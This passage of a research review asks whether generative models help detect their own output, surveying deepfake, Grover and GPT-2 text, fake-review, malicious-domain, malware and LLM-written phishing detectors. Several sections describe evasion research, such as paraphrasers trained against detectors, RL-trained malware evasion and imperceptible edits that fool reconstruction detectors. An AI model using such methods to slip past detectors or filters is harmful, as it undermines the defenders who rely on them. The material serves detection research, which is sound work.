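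Compressing images at random during training makes the file format a less useful clue. The classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained with Wang and colleagues' method kept 97.3% accuracy under the same compression. But blurring and compression can also remove evidence that an image is fake. In Wang and colleagues' tests, heavy use of both in training lowered average precision on the photo-sharpening program from 93.6% to 63.9%, because the program's output differs from a real photograph only in fine detail.

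A cleaner solution is to make every fake from a real image and train on both, so that the real and fake images match in format and subject and the first factor is close to 1. Shiohara and Yamasaki's self-blended images and Bao and colleagues' edited photographs are both made this way. To measure the effect of this pairing, Bao and colleagues kept the fakes from one adversarial round but replaced the matching originals with photographs from other sources. The round then added 1.1 points of accuracy instead of 3.9.

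Park and Owens, however, found that using real images whose captions had prompted the fakes made little difference. The two results are compatible because a shared caption matches only the subject of two images, whereas an edited photograph also has the same composition and resolution as its original. Park and Owens also used millions of images from many sources, which makes any one accidental cue less reliable.

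### Fakes in circulation

Researchers usually know how the fakes in their test sets were made. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead collected material that people had come across on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. For a detector that started with an AUROC near 1, a 50% drop leaves it at about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

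Open-source detectors with further training on the new material did better, and so did commercial detectors, but neither matched human forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

Later tests had similar results. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images with up-to-date methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.60. JPEG compression and image enhancement lowered performance further. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUROC of about 0.99 on controlled datasets and a score of 80 to 81% on fakes gathered from the internet.

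Part of the shortfall comes from poor tuning. The three open-source image detectors that had received further training scored between 61% and 69% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, against 82% for the best commercial product. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of the three, based on Ojha and colleagues' method, to 81% by choosing better training settings. This gain of at least 12 points required no new idea about forgery, and it is larger than any advantage a trained forger had over its control in the studies above. Comparisons between methods from different papers therefore deserve little weight unless each method was tuned equally carefully.

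Developers now tend to combine approaches. *FeatDistill* (2026), for example, trains on images from several current generators, reconstructed images and fakes altered to fool a detector, all degraded with blur, noise and distortion.

### When the generator does the detecting

In a few methods the generator's own weights take part in detection. DIRE, mentioned in the previous section, passes an image through a diffusion model that tries to rebuild it, and measures the error:

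e(x) = |x − R(x)|,

where R(x) is the rebuilt image. A diffusion model can rebuild its own output well, because that output is the sort of thing it makes. A photograph contains details that it cannot reproduce, so the error is larger. This is the reverse of Haloui and colleagues' method, because DIRE uses the generator as a model of fakes, a(x), and not of benign items, b(x).

*UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors. AEROBLADE uses only an autoencoder, the component that compresses images and restores them, and LaRE² measures the error in the compressed representation. DIRE trains a classifier on reconstruction errors, but some autoencoder methods need no detection training. These methods come close to same-model transfer, since they measure the error using weights trained only to produce images and then compare it with a threshold.

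The ability is narrow, however. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a DIRE detector trained on images from Stable Diffusion was 99.9% accurate on new images from that model, but 60.2% accurate on images from Midjourney and 50.2% on images from BigGAN. It averaged 70.7% over eight generators, while an ordinary classifier that was trained on the same fakes but doesn't use a generator for detection averaged 72.1%. Park and Owens tested AEROBLADE on several types of generator and found that it also generalised poorly.

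Relying on a single measurement also makes detectors vulnerable. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) showed in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that imperceptible changes to a fake can raise its reconstruction error enough for it to pass as real. Images altered to fool one such detector also fooled others, because they all depend on reconstruction error.

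Zhang and colleagues' own system combines generation and detection in one model. When judging an image, its detector can use the generator's internal features at every layer. The detector also trains on labelled real and fake images, so its scores do not show how much the generator contributes. On Bao and colleagues' three benchmarks, the system was 99.2% accurate on images from the ten synthetic generators, better than Bao and colleagues' own detector, and 88.6% accurate on the second benchmark. On DeepfakeJudge-Detect, which includes photographs with small edits, it labelled nearly every image fake, including real photographs.

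## Grover, a news generator used to detect its own output

The idea that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself comes from Grover, a model that Zellers and colleagues built in 2019 to write fake news and then adapted to detect it. The image detectors at the end of the last section used a generator's weights to measure how well it could rebuild a picture. Zellers and colleagues instead used Grover's weights as the starting point for a classifier, which they then trained on thousands of labelled articles. It outperformed every other detector they tried. Their experiments don't show how much of the advantage came from learning to generate news, and OpenAI soon found that a model built for reading text detected another generator's output better than that generator did.

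### How Grover writes and how it classifies

Grover is a language model with the same architecture as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced a few months earlier. It writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What was new was that users could control a whole article. Zellers and colleagues divided each article into five fields (the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body) and put markers at the start and end of each. To generate a body, a user supplies some of the other fields, and the software adds the marker that opens a body. Grover then predicts tokens until it produces the closing marker. The user can go on to generate a plausible author, and then a new headline that suits the body better.

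Grover trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. The team randomly split each article's fields into two sets and had Grover predict one set, then the other. They also dropped some fields at random so it would learn to work from incomplete information. Grover was never rewarded for deceiving anyone. Like the GAN generator that Haloui and colleagues used for detection, it learned b(x) by imitating benign items, in this case ordinary news.

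Grover's fake articles were still persuasive. When it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters found the rewrites more trustworthy than the originals, giving them an average score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19.

Zellers and colleagues built the detector from a copy of Grover's weights saved at step 700,000 of its training, while the generator used the weights from step 800,000. They added a special token at the end of each article and a single layer that uses the model's internal state at that token to classify the article as "human" or "machine". They trained the detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 Grover-written articles and tested it on 8,000 others. The earlier copy was meant to limit the overlap between generator and detector, but the two still have a great deal in common because they come from the same training run.

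The detector classifies articles by whether a human or a machine wrote them, not by whether they are true. Zellers and colleagues point out that machines also generate truthful news from templates.

### The numbers behind the claim

The table gives each detector's accuracy against three sizes of Grover generator. Half the test articles were human-written, so guessing would score 50%. BERT is a model that reads text in both directions and usually classifies better than models that read only from left to right. FastText counts short word sequences.

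| Detector | Parameters | Generator: 1.5 billion | Generator: 355 million | Generator: 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| BERT | 340 million | 73.1% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Grover | 124 million | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
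| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 71.9% | 83.5% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

In the well-known comparison, Grover detects generated news with 92% accuracy and its best rival, BERT, with 73%, but that version of Grover has more than four times as many parameters as the BERT model. When the two are about the same size, Grover leads BERT by 7.7 points against the largest generator, and by only 2.9 points among the smallest models. More than half of the 19-point gap therefore disappears once size is roughly matched.

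Zellers and colleagues also showed the detectors pairs of articles with the same metadata, one human-written and one from Grover, and had them pick out the fake. The largest Grover was right 97.4% of the time. It was evidently better at comparing two articles than at judging one alone, but a platform would need it to judge articles alone. If the errors in the single-article test fell equally on human and machine articles, the detector would wrongly flag 8% of human-written articles. On a site where 1% of articles came from Grover, only about one in ten flagged articles would be machine-written.

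### The missing tail

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's lead to how it samples words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling from all of them occasionally produces a bizarre one. Nucleus sampling avoids this by drawing only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p. With p at 0.96, it never uses the least likely 4% of the distribution, called the tail.

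Human writers have no such restriction. If Grover's probabilities described human writing perfectly, each human-written token would fall inside the permitted set with probability p, and a human article of n tokens would stay inside it throughout with probability pⁿ. For an article of 500 tokens and p = 0.96, that is

0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014,

or about one in 730 million. On average, 20 of the 500 tokens would come from the tail, whereas an article by Grover would contain none. Short texts reveal much less. A human comment of 50 tokens has a 13% chance of staying inside the set.

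Which words fall in the tail depends on the generator's own probabilities. A token that Grover would never have generated may not be unusual under a model that ranks words differently, such as BERT. On this account, Grover is best at detecting its own output because it can most accurately locate where the tail was cut off.

Grover's text can still be detected without the cut. Grover trains only on human writing, never on its own output, so one odd word can lead it into text unlike its training data, where further odd words become more likely. Zellers and colleagues found that articles sampled without the cut drifted further from human writing as they got longer. Detection was hardest when p was roughly between 0.92 and 0.98, which limits the drift without cutting too much. The accuracies in the table are for the value of p that was hardest for each detector on a separate set of articles.

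The value of p that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT than for a Grover of similar size. This also fits the explanation, because if BERT is poor at locating the tail, cutting off more of it gives BERT little extra help.

The explanation seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but it

 concerns how a user samples from the model, which has little to do with how convincing the articles are. Anyone with the generator's weights, the metadata and the value of p could check each token against the permitted set without training a classifier at all. An attacker who fine-tunes the generator, meaning trains it further on other text, moves the tail.

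### How much did generating help?

GPT-2 shares Grover's left-to-right architecture but was not trained specifically on news. It was much worse than Grover at predicting news articles, by more than five points of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Some of Grover's lead over GPT-2 may therefore come from its training on news. Zellers and colleagues did adapt BERT to news, but BERT does not process text left to right. GPT-2 and BERT each lack one of Grover's two advantages, so the table does not show how much each one contributed. A left-to-right model trained on a different collection of news would have been a better control.

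GPT-2 is also a generator, but this gave it no consistent advantage in detection. Of the two mid-sized models, BERT was better at detecting text from the largest and smallest Grovers, and GPT-2 was better with the middle one, although BERT had the benefit of being adapted to news.

Zellers and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples. A detector built on a generator's weights stayed around 50% accuracy, no better than chance, when its only machine-written training text was 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover. Adding articles from the 355-million-parameter Grover raised accuracy to about 78%. With thousands of examples from the largest Grover, accuracy reached 92%, and with still more it reached 98%. The chance-level result does not prove that the weights held no useful information, since a new classification layer needs examples before it can use any.

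OpenAI tried a more direct way to get that information. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) used the largest GPT-2, with no further training, to calculate a text's total probability and compared it with a threshold. This narrow form of same-model transfer worked fairly well, with 83 to 85% accuracy on text GPT-2 wrote by choosing among its 40 likeliest tokens at each step. But a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 93% on the same kind of text from the largest model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on product reviews, the original model's accuracy at detecting the fine-tuned version's output fell to 76%.

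Which of the two methods works better may depend on the details. Solaiman and colleagues describe a Facebook study in which a model similar to GPT-2, used without detection training, beat a simple linear classifier.

### Better detectors that do not generate

Solaiman and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, to detect GPT-2's text. It identified the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same capacity. They call this "in part contrary" to the Grover result and suggest that reading in both directions helps a model detect generated text, even though that design is less useful for writing. Zellers and colleagues had not tried RoBERTa, and Solaiman and colleagues compared it with GPT-2, not Grover. Still, the finding casts doubt on whether a detector needs to resemble the generator and raises the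 possibility that BERT was simply a weak baseline.

Detection accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training examples. A RoBERTa detector trained on text that the largest GPT-2 model generated by sampling each token from the 40 most likely was 99.1% accurate on more text of that kind. On text sampled from the same model without that limit, it was 50.2% accurate, about the same as guessing. A detector trained on nucleus samples instead was between 94% and 97% accurate on all three kinds of samples.

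Skill at generating can even be a handicap. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used 23 language models, with no detection training, to detect text from 15 generators. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a text x and calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where p is the probability under the detecting model and x̃ is an altered copy. Machine-written text tends to sit on a local peak, so that almost any change makes it less probable and d(x) is large. Human text sits on such peaks less often.

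Models did have some advantage in detecting their own text. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.87 to 0.89 for smaller models in its family and 0.84 for a small GPT-2. But on text from ChatGPT, OPT-6.7B scored only 0.58, while OPT-125M, about a fiftieth of its size, scored 0.81. Averaged over all the generators, OPT-125M scored within 0.07 of each generator's score on its own text.

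Training had a similar effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested copies of several models saved at different points in training, and the final copy was consistently the worst detector. They suggest that a large, fully trained model fits human writing so well that it scores human text about as highly as machine text, while a smaller or partly trained model gives higher scores to machine-written text in general. These generators are old and weak by current standards, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better generator is a better detector. It may not apply to detectors trained on labelled examples, since larger Grovers were better at detecting.

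### A paraphraser trained against a detector

Many detectors fail when someone paraphrases machine-written text. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) addresses this by training a paraphraser and a detector together. The paraphraser rewrites machine-written text, and its reward is the detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the result. The detector trains on human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases. It is a RoBERTa model separate from the paraphraser, so it doesn't use any generator's weights.

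Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text from eight language models, paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training. RADAR's AUROC was 0.857, and the best rival's was 0.651. That rival, which measures only how uncertain a language model is at each token, scored 0.472 on the original text, so it was hardly a usable detector. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, a more realistic rival, fell from 0.900 on the original text to 0.627 on the paraphrases. RADAR scored 0.856 on the original text, below both OpenAI's detector and the best method, which scored 0.904. Protection against paraphrasing therefore lowered performance on the original text, though Hu and colleagues report that giving machine text more weight in training improved both scores for one of the eight models.

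Hu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include the same detector trained on paraphrases from a paraphraser that never adapts, so the improvement could come mostly from seeing paraphrases at all. Bao and colleagues ran that kind of control for images, described in the last section, and found that an adapting forger improved detection further. RADAR also produced a better paraphraser, whose rewriting GPT-3.5-Turbo rated above that of the model it started from. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the paraphraser had become better at detecting.

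Products were less successful than these experiments. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector trained on text from 34 models, but withdrew it by July. According to Hu and colleagues, the detector caught 26% of machine-written text in a difficult English test and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

### Can a model recognise its own text?

Researchers can test the original intuition more simply with chatbots, by asking a model whether it wrote a given text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models this way, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, a tenth of them its own. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, and no model exceeded the 90% it would have scored by always answering "no".

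When the models had to name a text's author from a list of the ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. Their stated reasons suggest that they associated good writing with those two families. Bai and colleagues also quote GPT-5's reasoning that it should not claim authorship unless it was certain, so some of the failure may be due to reluctance rather than inability.

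Earlier results were mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models had some ability to recognise their own text and became very good at it after fine-tuning, and another in which they just chose whichever answer seemed best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites an experiment in which the chat version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model recognised its own writing, while the base version, which had not had chat training, did poorly. Both versions can generate text, so being able to generate it was not enough to recognise it in that experiment.

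A model's internal predictions may contain information that its answers do not. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how uncertain chat models were about the next token when reading their own text and when reading other models' text. In a test of five models, each was least uncertain about its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, where uncertainty was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on the model's own text, equivalent to choosing among 10 to 33% fewer equally likely tokens.

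So a large model processes its own text differently, and a researcher who can read its probabilities could perhaps build a detector on that difference. But the detector would recognise only that model's writing, so it would help against an attacker only if the attacker used that model and few honest people did.

### Should developers release generators?

Zellers and colleagues concluded from Grover's success that if the generator is the best detector, keeping it private deprives defenders of their best tool. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Zellers argued that Grover could do little damage because its long articles were easy to detect and an adversary would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. He also argued that withholding it would achieve little, because anyone could train an equivalent for about $35,000, and that researchers needed the weights to study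 attacks and build detectors. The team published the smaller models and at first gave the largest only to research groups that applied, more than 30 of which received it.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but objected that it also enables misuse and that the defences can fail. Their partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover then missed most of the model's output. Grover still labelled nearly all human text correctly, so they suggested that an account would deserve suspicion if Grover flagged even 1 or 2% of its posts. This inference holds only if Grover wrongly flags well below 1% of human posts.

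Grover's results also weaken the argument. Zellers expected serious adversaries to train bigger models than his, and this was the case he worried about most. But a released generator is a much poorer defence against a larger one. The 355-million-parameter Grover was only 80.8% accurate against the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the smallest was 70.1% accurate.

The claim that detection requires the generator's weights is even weaker. In May 2019, OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 while withholding the two largest models. A detector like RoBERTa needs only samples from the generator, so a developer can help defenders without releasing the generator itself. The team's project page, *Grover* (2019), predicted that strong detectors would also be strong generators, but RoBERTa was a strong detector even though it is not designed to generate text.

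Zellers reasonably objected to such compromises because he thought that limited access to a model would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research. A fixed set of samples covers only the sampling methods and subjects its publisher thought of, and the accuracy of OpenAI's detector fell to chance when the sampling method changed. Researchers with the weights can generate the missing cases. Attackers with the weights can too, and they can also practise against a published detector, a risk that Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged when they released theirs.

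## Spam, fake-review and malware filters trained on generated evasions

People who send spam and malware keep changing their messages and files until something gets past the filter. Developers can try to stay ahead by training the filter on evasions generated by a model. This is usually data transfer, and it carries the same risk as OpenAI's text detector: the filter may learn one generator's patterns and fail on everything else.

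### Fake reviews

Stanton and Irissappane (2019), in *GANs for Semi-Supervised Opinion Spam Detection*, built SpamGAN to detect fake hotel reviews. To the usual generator and discriminator of a GAN, it adds a classifier that estimates whether a review is spam. The generator writes reviews of a specified class, spam or genuine. The classifier trains on real labelled reviews and on generated ones, which are labelled with the class specified to the generator.

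For each review, the generator earns the reward

R = 2DC / (D + C),

where D is the discriminator's score for realism and C is the probability that the classifier gives to the requested kind. The reward is high only when both scores are. The generator therefore competes with the discriminator but cooperates with the classifier, since it earns more when the classifier labels its spam correctly. This is co-training, but the generator never practises evading the detector. It also writes genuine reviews, so it learns b(x) as well as a(x).

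Stanton and Irissappane used 1,596 labelled reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fakes written by paid online workers, and set aside a fifth for testing. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with and without the other two networks. Ten per cent of the training labels is about 130 reviews.

| Share of labels used | Classifier alone | SpamGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 30% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
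| 50% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 70% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| 100% | 82.7% | 86.2% |

Stanton and Irissappane present SpamGAN as a method for when labels are scarce. With 10% of the labels, it beat the published methods they tested it against, but their own classifier did better without the GAN. They attribute this to GANs needing more examples. With more labels, SpamGAN beat the classifier alone by between 1.6 and 4.7 points. All the test reviews were human-written, so the gain can't come from recognising the generator's phrasing. A generator trained without a discriminator might have helped as much, but they did not try one. Adding 32,297 unlabelled reviews made the generated text more realistic but lowered accuracy to 84.5% when all the labels were used, perhaps because the generator had at first trained on those reviews with random labels.

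In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues tested existing detectors on a new generator. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews, prompted it with real reviews, and used a second model to discard outputs whose sentiment had changed. When 80 volunteers tried to pick the real review out of four, they did little better than guessing.

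The software did better than the volunteers, but not by enough to be useful. Adelani and colleagues measured each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fake reviews it misses equals the share of genuine reviews it flags. Guessing gives 50%. The rate was 40.7% for Grover, 38.5% for GLTR, which checks how highly a language model ranks each word, and 23.5% for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. If one review in ten were fake, only about 27% of the reviews OpenAI's detector flagged at this threshold would be fake.

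Grover's score is weak evidence against the idea that a generator can detect its own output, because these reviews were not news and came from a different generator. It does show that Grover's ability to detect its own articles did not carry over to these reviews. The best of the three detectors doesn't generate text, but it had the advantage of training on GPT-2 samples.

### Malicious domain names

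Some malware finds its operator's server by generating hundreds or thousands of domain names a day. A defender has to block all of them, because the operator needs to register only one. Many of these names look like random letters, which makes them easy to detect. *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) trained a GAN to generate names that resemble those of popular websites, then added its output to the training data of a separate detector. The detector was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used features such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants.

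The generated names were hard to catch even for a detector trained on them. A random forest trained on names from the GAN and from ten existing malware families caught 48% of the GAN's names but at least 85% of each family's.

To test hardening, Anderson and colleagues withheld one malware family at a time. They trained the detector on the other nine, with or without 10,000 names from the GAN, and measured how many of the withheld family's names it caught at a 1% false positive rate. This design tests data transfer on a held-out attack at a realistic false positive rate, and few studies in this field are as well designed.

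The benefit was small. Average detection across the ten families rose from 82.2% to 83.0%, calculated from the paper's rows, which do not match its printed averages of 68% and 70%. Detection rose by four points for three of the families that were hardest to catch (from 67% to 71% for pykspa) and by one point for another. It did not change for four families, including the hardest, at 54%, and fell by two and three points for the remaining two. Anderson and colleagues did not compare these names with names from the generator before its adversarial rounds, so even this small gain may not be due to the generator learning to evade detection.

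They also warn that the more closely the generated names match legitimate ones, the more a detector trained to treat the generated names as malicious will flag legitimate names too.

### Malware that learns to evade

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained an attacker to disguise Windows malware. For each file, the attacker chose up to ten edits from a list meant to preserve the file's behaviour. It earned a reward of 10 if the detector then classified the file as benign, and 0 otherwise. The detector, an ensemble of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

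On malware that was not in its training data, the trained attacker evaded the detector 12% of the time for ransomware and 24% for a general collection. Choosing edits at random evaded it 9% and 23% of the time. On two other kinds of malware, the trained attacker's evasion rate was one percentage point higher than that of random edits. Learning which edits to use therefore added very little, and most of the evasion came from the list of edits itself.

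Anderson and colleagues then added 1,543 evasive ransomware files, produced during the attacker's training, to the detector's training data. The attacker's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight of the 200 test files. The same attacker made the training and test evasions, and it did not train again after the detector changed, whereas a real adversary would. Anderson and colleagues also did not retrain the detector on the same number of unmodified ransomware files for comparison, or report its false positive rate after adding the evasive files.

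More seriously, the paper acknowledges that the retrained detector may have learned to recognise files edited with the software used in the study, which leaves traces such as unusual names for parts of a file. That would not help against an attacker who used another tool, and it could cause false alarms on harmless files. Two of ten evasive files checked also no longer ran properly, so some of the "attacks" in the training data were broken programs.

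### Do the generated attacks have to be realistic?

Checking that altered malware still runs is slow, and many researchers skip it. They change the numbers a detector uses to represent a file without checking whether a working file could have those numbers. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on these unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones, which took between 4 and 22,650 times as long to generate. Most of these attackers are search procedures that don't learn from one item to the next. The experiments therefore test data transfer, without training a system to attack.

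For text, the simple attack misspells important words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. A spelling checker caught 87% of the successful misspelling attacks and 7% of the synonym attacks. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the simple attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly changes every feature of the traffic in the direction that most increases the detector's error. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together. For example, it keeps the total number of bytes equal to the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For malware, PGD was again one of the simple attacks, and the realistic one, AIMED, edits actual files and runs them to check that they work.

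The table shows how often a classifier was still right after the realistic attack. "Cheap" and "realistic" refer to the attacks used in training. For malware, the "cheap" attack was PGD.

| Task | No hardening | Cheap | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
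| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic attacks partly protected the text models, fully protected the botnet detector and gave the malware detector practically no protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the text models for four times as long and gave the malware detector four times as many unrealistic examples, but neither change protected as well as realistic training.

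The right-hand column overstates the benefit of realistic training, because the same attack generated both the training and test examples. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested a second synonym attack, PWWS, that no model had trained on. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy against PWWS by 13 to 27 points, while training on misspellings raised it by 7 to 10. The benefit of realistic training therefore carried over to a held-out attack, though PWWS works in much the same way as TextFooler.

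To explain why the tasks differ, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the two attacks make to the same item. If u is the change made by the cheap attack and v the change made by the realistic one, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|),

which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks relied mostly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from a port used for encrypted web traffic, so a detector that learned to resist PGD there could also resist FENCE.

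They also measured how far each attack moves an item, as a multiple of the item's distance from the nearest correctly classified item of the class it is imitating. AIMED moved malware by 42 times that distance, while the attacks that need little compute moved it by no more than 0.02 times. Distance explains the botnet results less well, since FENCE moved items about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets, yet training on PGD still gave full protection. The direction in which an attack moves items seems to be the better explanation, but the evidence comes from only three kinds of task.

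One of the malware attacks that took little compute to generate satisfied every constraint that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but those constraints covered only some of the rules that a real file obeys. Training on this attack left the detector slightly worse, at 75.8%. Before starting a large training run, a developer could check whether generated attacks are likely to help by comparing the direction in which they change a file's features with that of a few real attacks.

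The perfect botnet scores should be treated with some caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues computed them from attack traffic alone, where a detector that flags everything also scores 100%. Training on PGD hardly changed AUROC on ordinary test data, which is reassuring, but the AUROC for Rbot was only 0.64 before that training. Training on the realistic attack lowered AUROC for all three botnets, in one case from 0.80 to 0.72.

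### Phishing written by language models

Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, and language models can now write them fluently. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) report in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* that filters trained on older collections of email lost up to 40 points of accuracy on messages written by a language model. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a simple classifier caught 67.0% of 88 phishing messages from ChatGPT and Llama, and 72.7% after extra cleaning of the text. That is a difference of only five messages, and because the test contained only phishing, it can't show how often the classifier flags legitimate email.

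In *SoK*, a review of research on machine-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten existing detectors, without retraining them, on human-written and machine-written messages. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written messages, and the best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages came from different collections, so machine authorship may not be the cause of the drop.

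In a more controlled comparison, the procedure for writing the phishing stayed the same and only the model changed. The same detector scored 0.64 on messages from Llama, 0.35 on those from GPT-5.4 and 0.19 on those from Claude. A filter trained and tested on one model's phishing could therefore score much better or much worse than it would on another's.

Changes in benign messages are part of the difficulty. Chen, Wu and colleagues measured persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority and friendliness. In human-written mail, phishing used these techniques more than legitimate messages did, which made them a useful clue. Language models raised their use in both, and for most combinations of techniques the rise was larger in legitimate mail. Both parts of the ratio a(x)/b(x) increased, and the clue lost most of its value. A filter trained on generated phishing and old legitimate mail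 would miss the rise in legitimate mail.

Generated training data can easily make detection worse. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes training data that includes 41,333 phishing messages and 6,242 legitimate ones from a language model. The phishing is closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing was, which should make it useful for training. But 87% of the generated messages are phishing, so a filter could also learn to treat machine-written prose as suspicious, even though many honest people now use a model to draft email.

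Testing on generated legitimate mail can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) presents a test for AI agents that handle email, with 1,000 phishing messages that Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote around real malicious links. The rules for the legitimate messages barred urgent language and requests to verify an account, and in 98.4% of these messages the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. An agent that only checks for this match appears to raise very few false alarms, but its false positive rate rises sharply on legitimate mail that links to other sites, as a delivery notice or a newsletter might.

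### Does the model that writes phishing recognise it?

A direct test would have several models write both phishing and legitimate mail, then have each model judge all of it. If writing helps with recognition, a model should detect its own phishing better than other models do, without flagging more legitimate mail. This would still test only the effect of being able to write phishing, not of being trained to write it, since developers train these models to refuse such requests.

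The closest evidence comes from Toth and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite each of 3,300 real emails in six versions. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, with no detection training, then sorted the originals and rewrites into phishing, spam and valid mail. An older Gemini model had already filled in missing links and attachment names for most of the originals. Gemini was up to two points more accurate on the rewrites than on the originals, while Qwen was less accurate on the rewrites. This is consistent with models being better at judging text from their own family, but Gemini was also the more consistent detector in general, and Toth and colleagues did not compare text written by different models.

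Given only the subject and body, Qwen passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid and flagged 29 valid emails as phishing, while Gemini passed 33 and flagged 398. If a third of the 23,100 emails were valid, the false positive rates were about 0.4% for Qwen and 5% for Gemini. When Gemini was also given the sender, links and attachments, it passed only 13 phishing emails and flagged 215 valid ones. A stricter threshold could not have reduced both kinds of error.

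False positive rates vary even more in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025). On English email, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate messages, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok-3 24.1%. The catch rates of 89% to 100% are weaker evidence, because they are consistent with a test that had as few as nine phishing emails. All three models can write a fluent email, but they were not similarly good at judging one. Claude's false positive rate rose to 17.1% in Chinese and 30.6% in Bangla, while GPT-4o's stayed below 15% in all four languages tested.

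## Jailbreak classifiers trained on generated attacks

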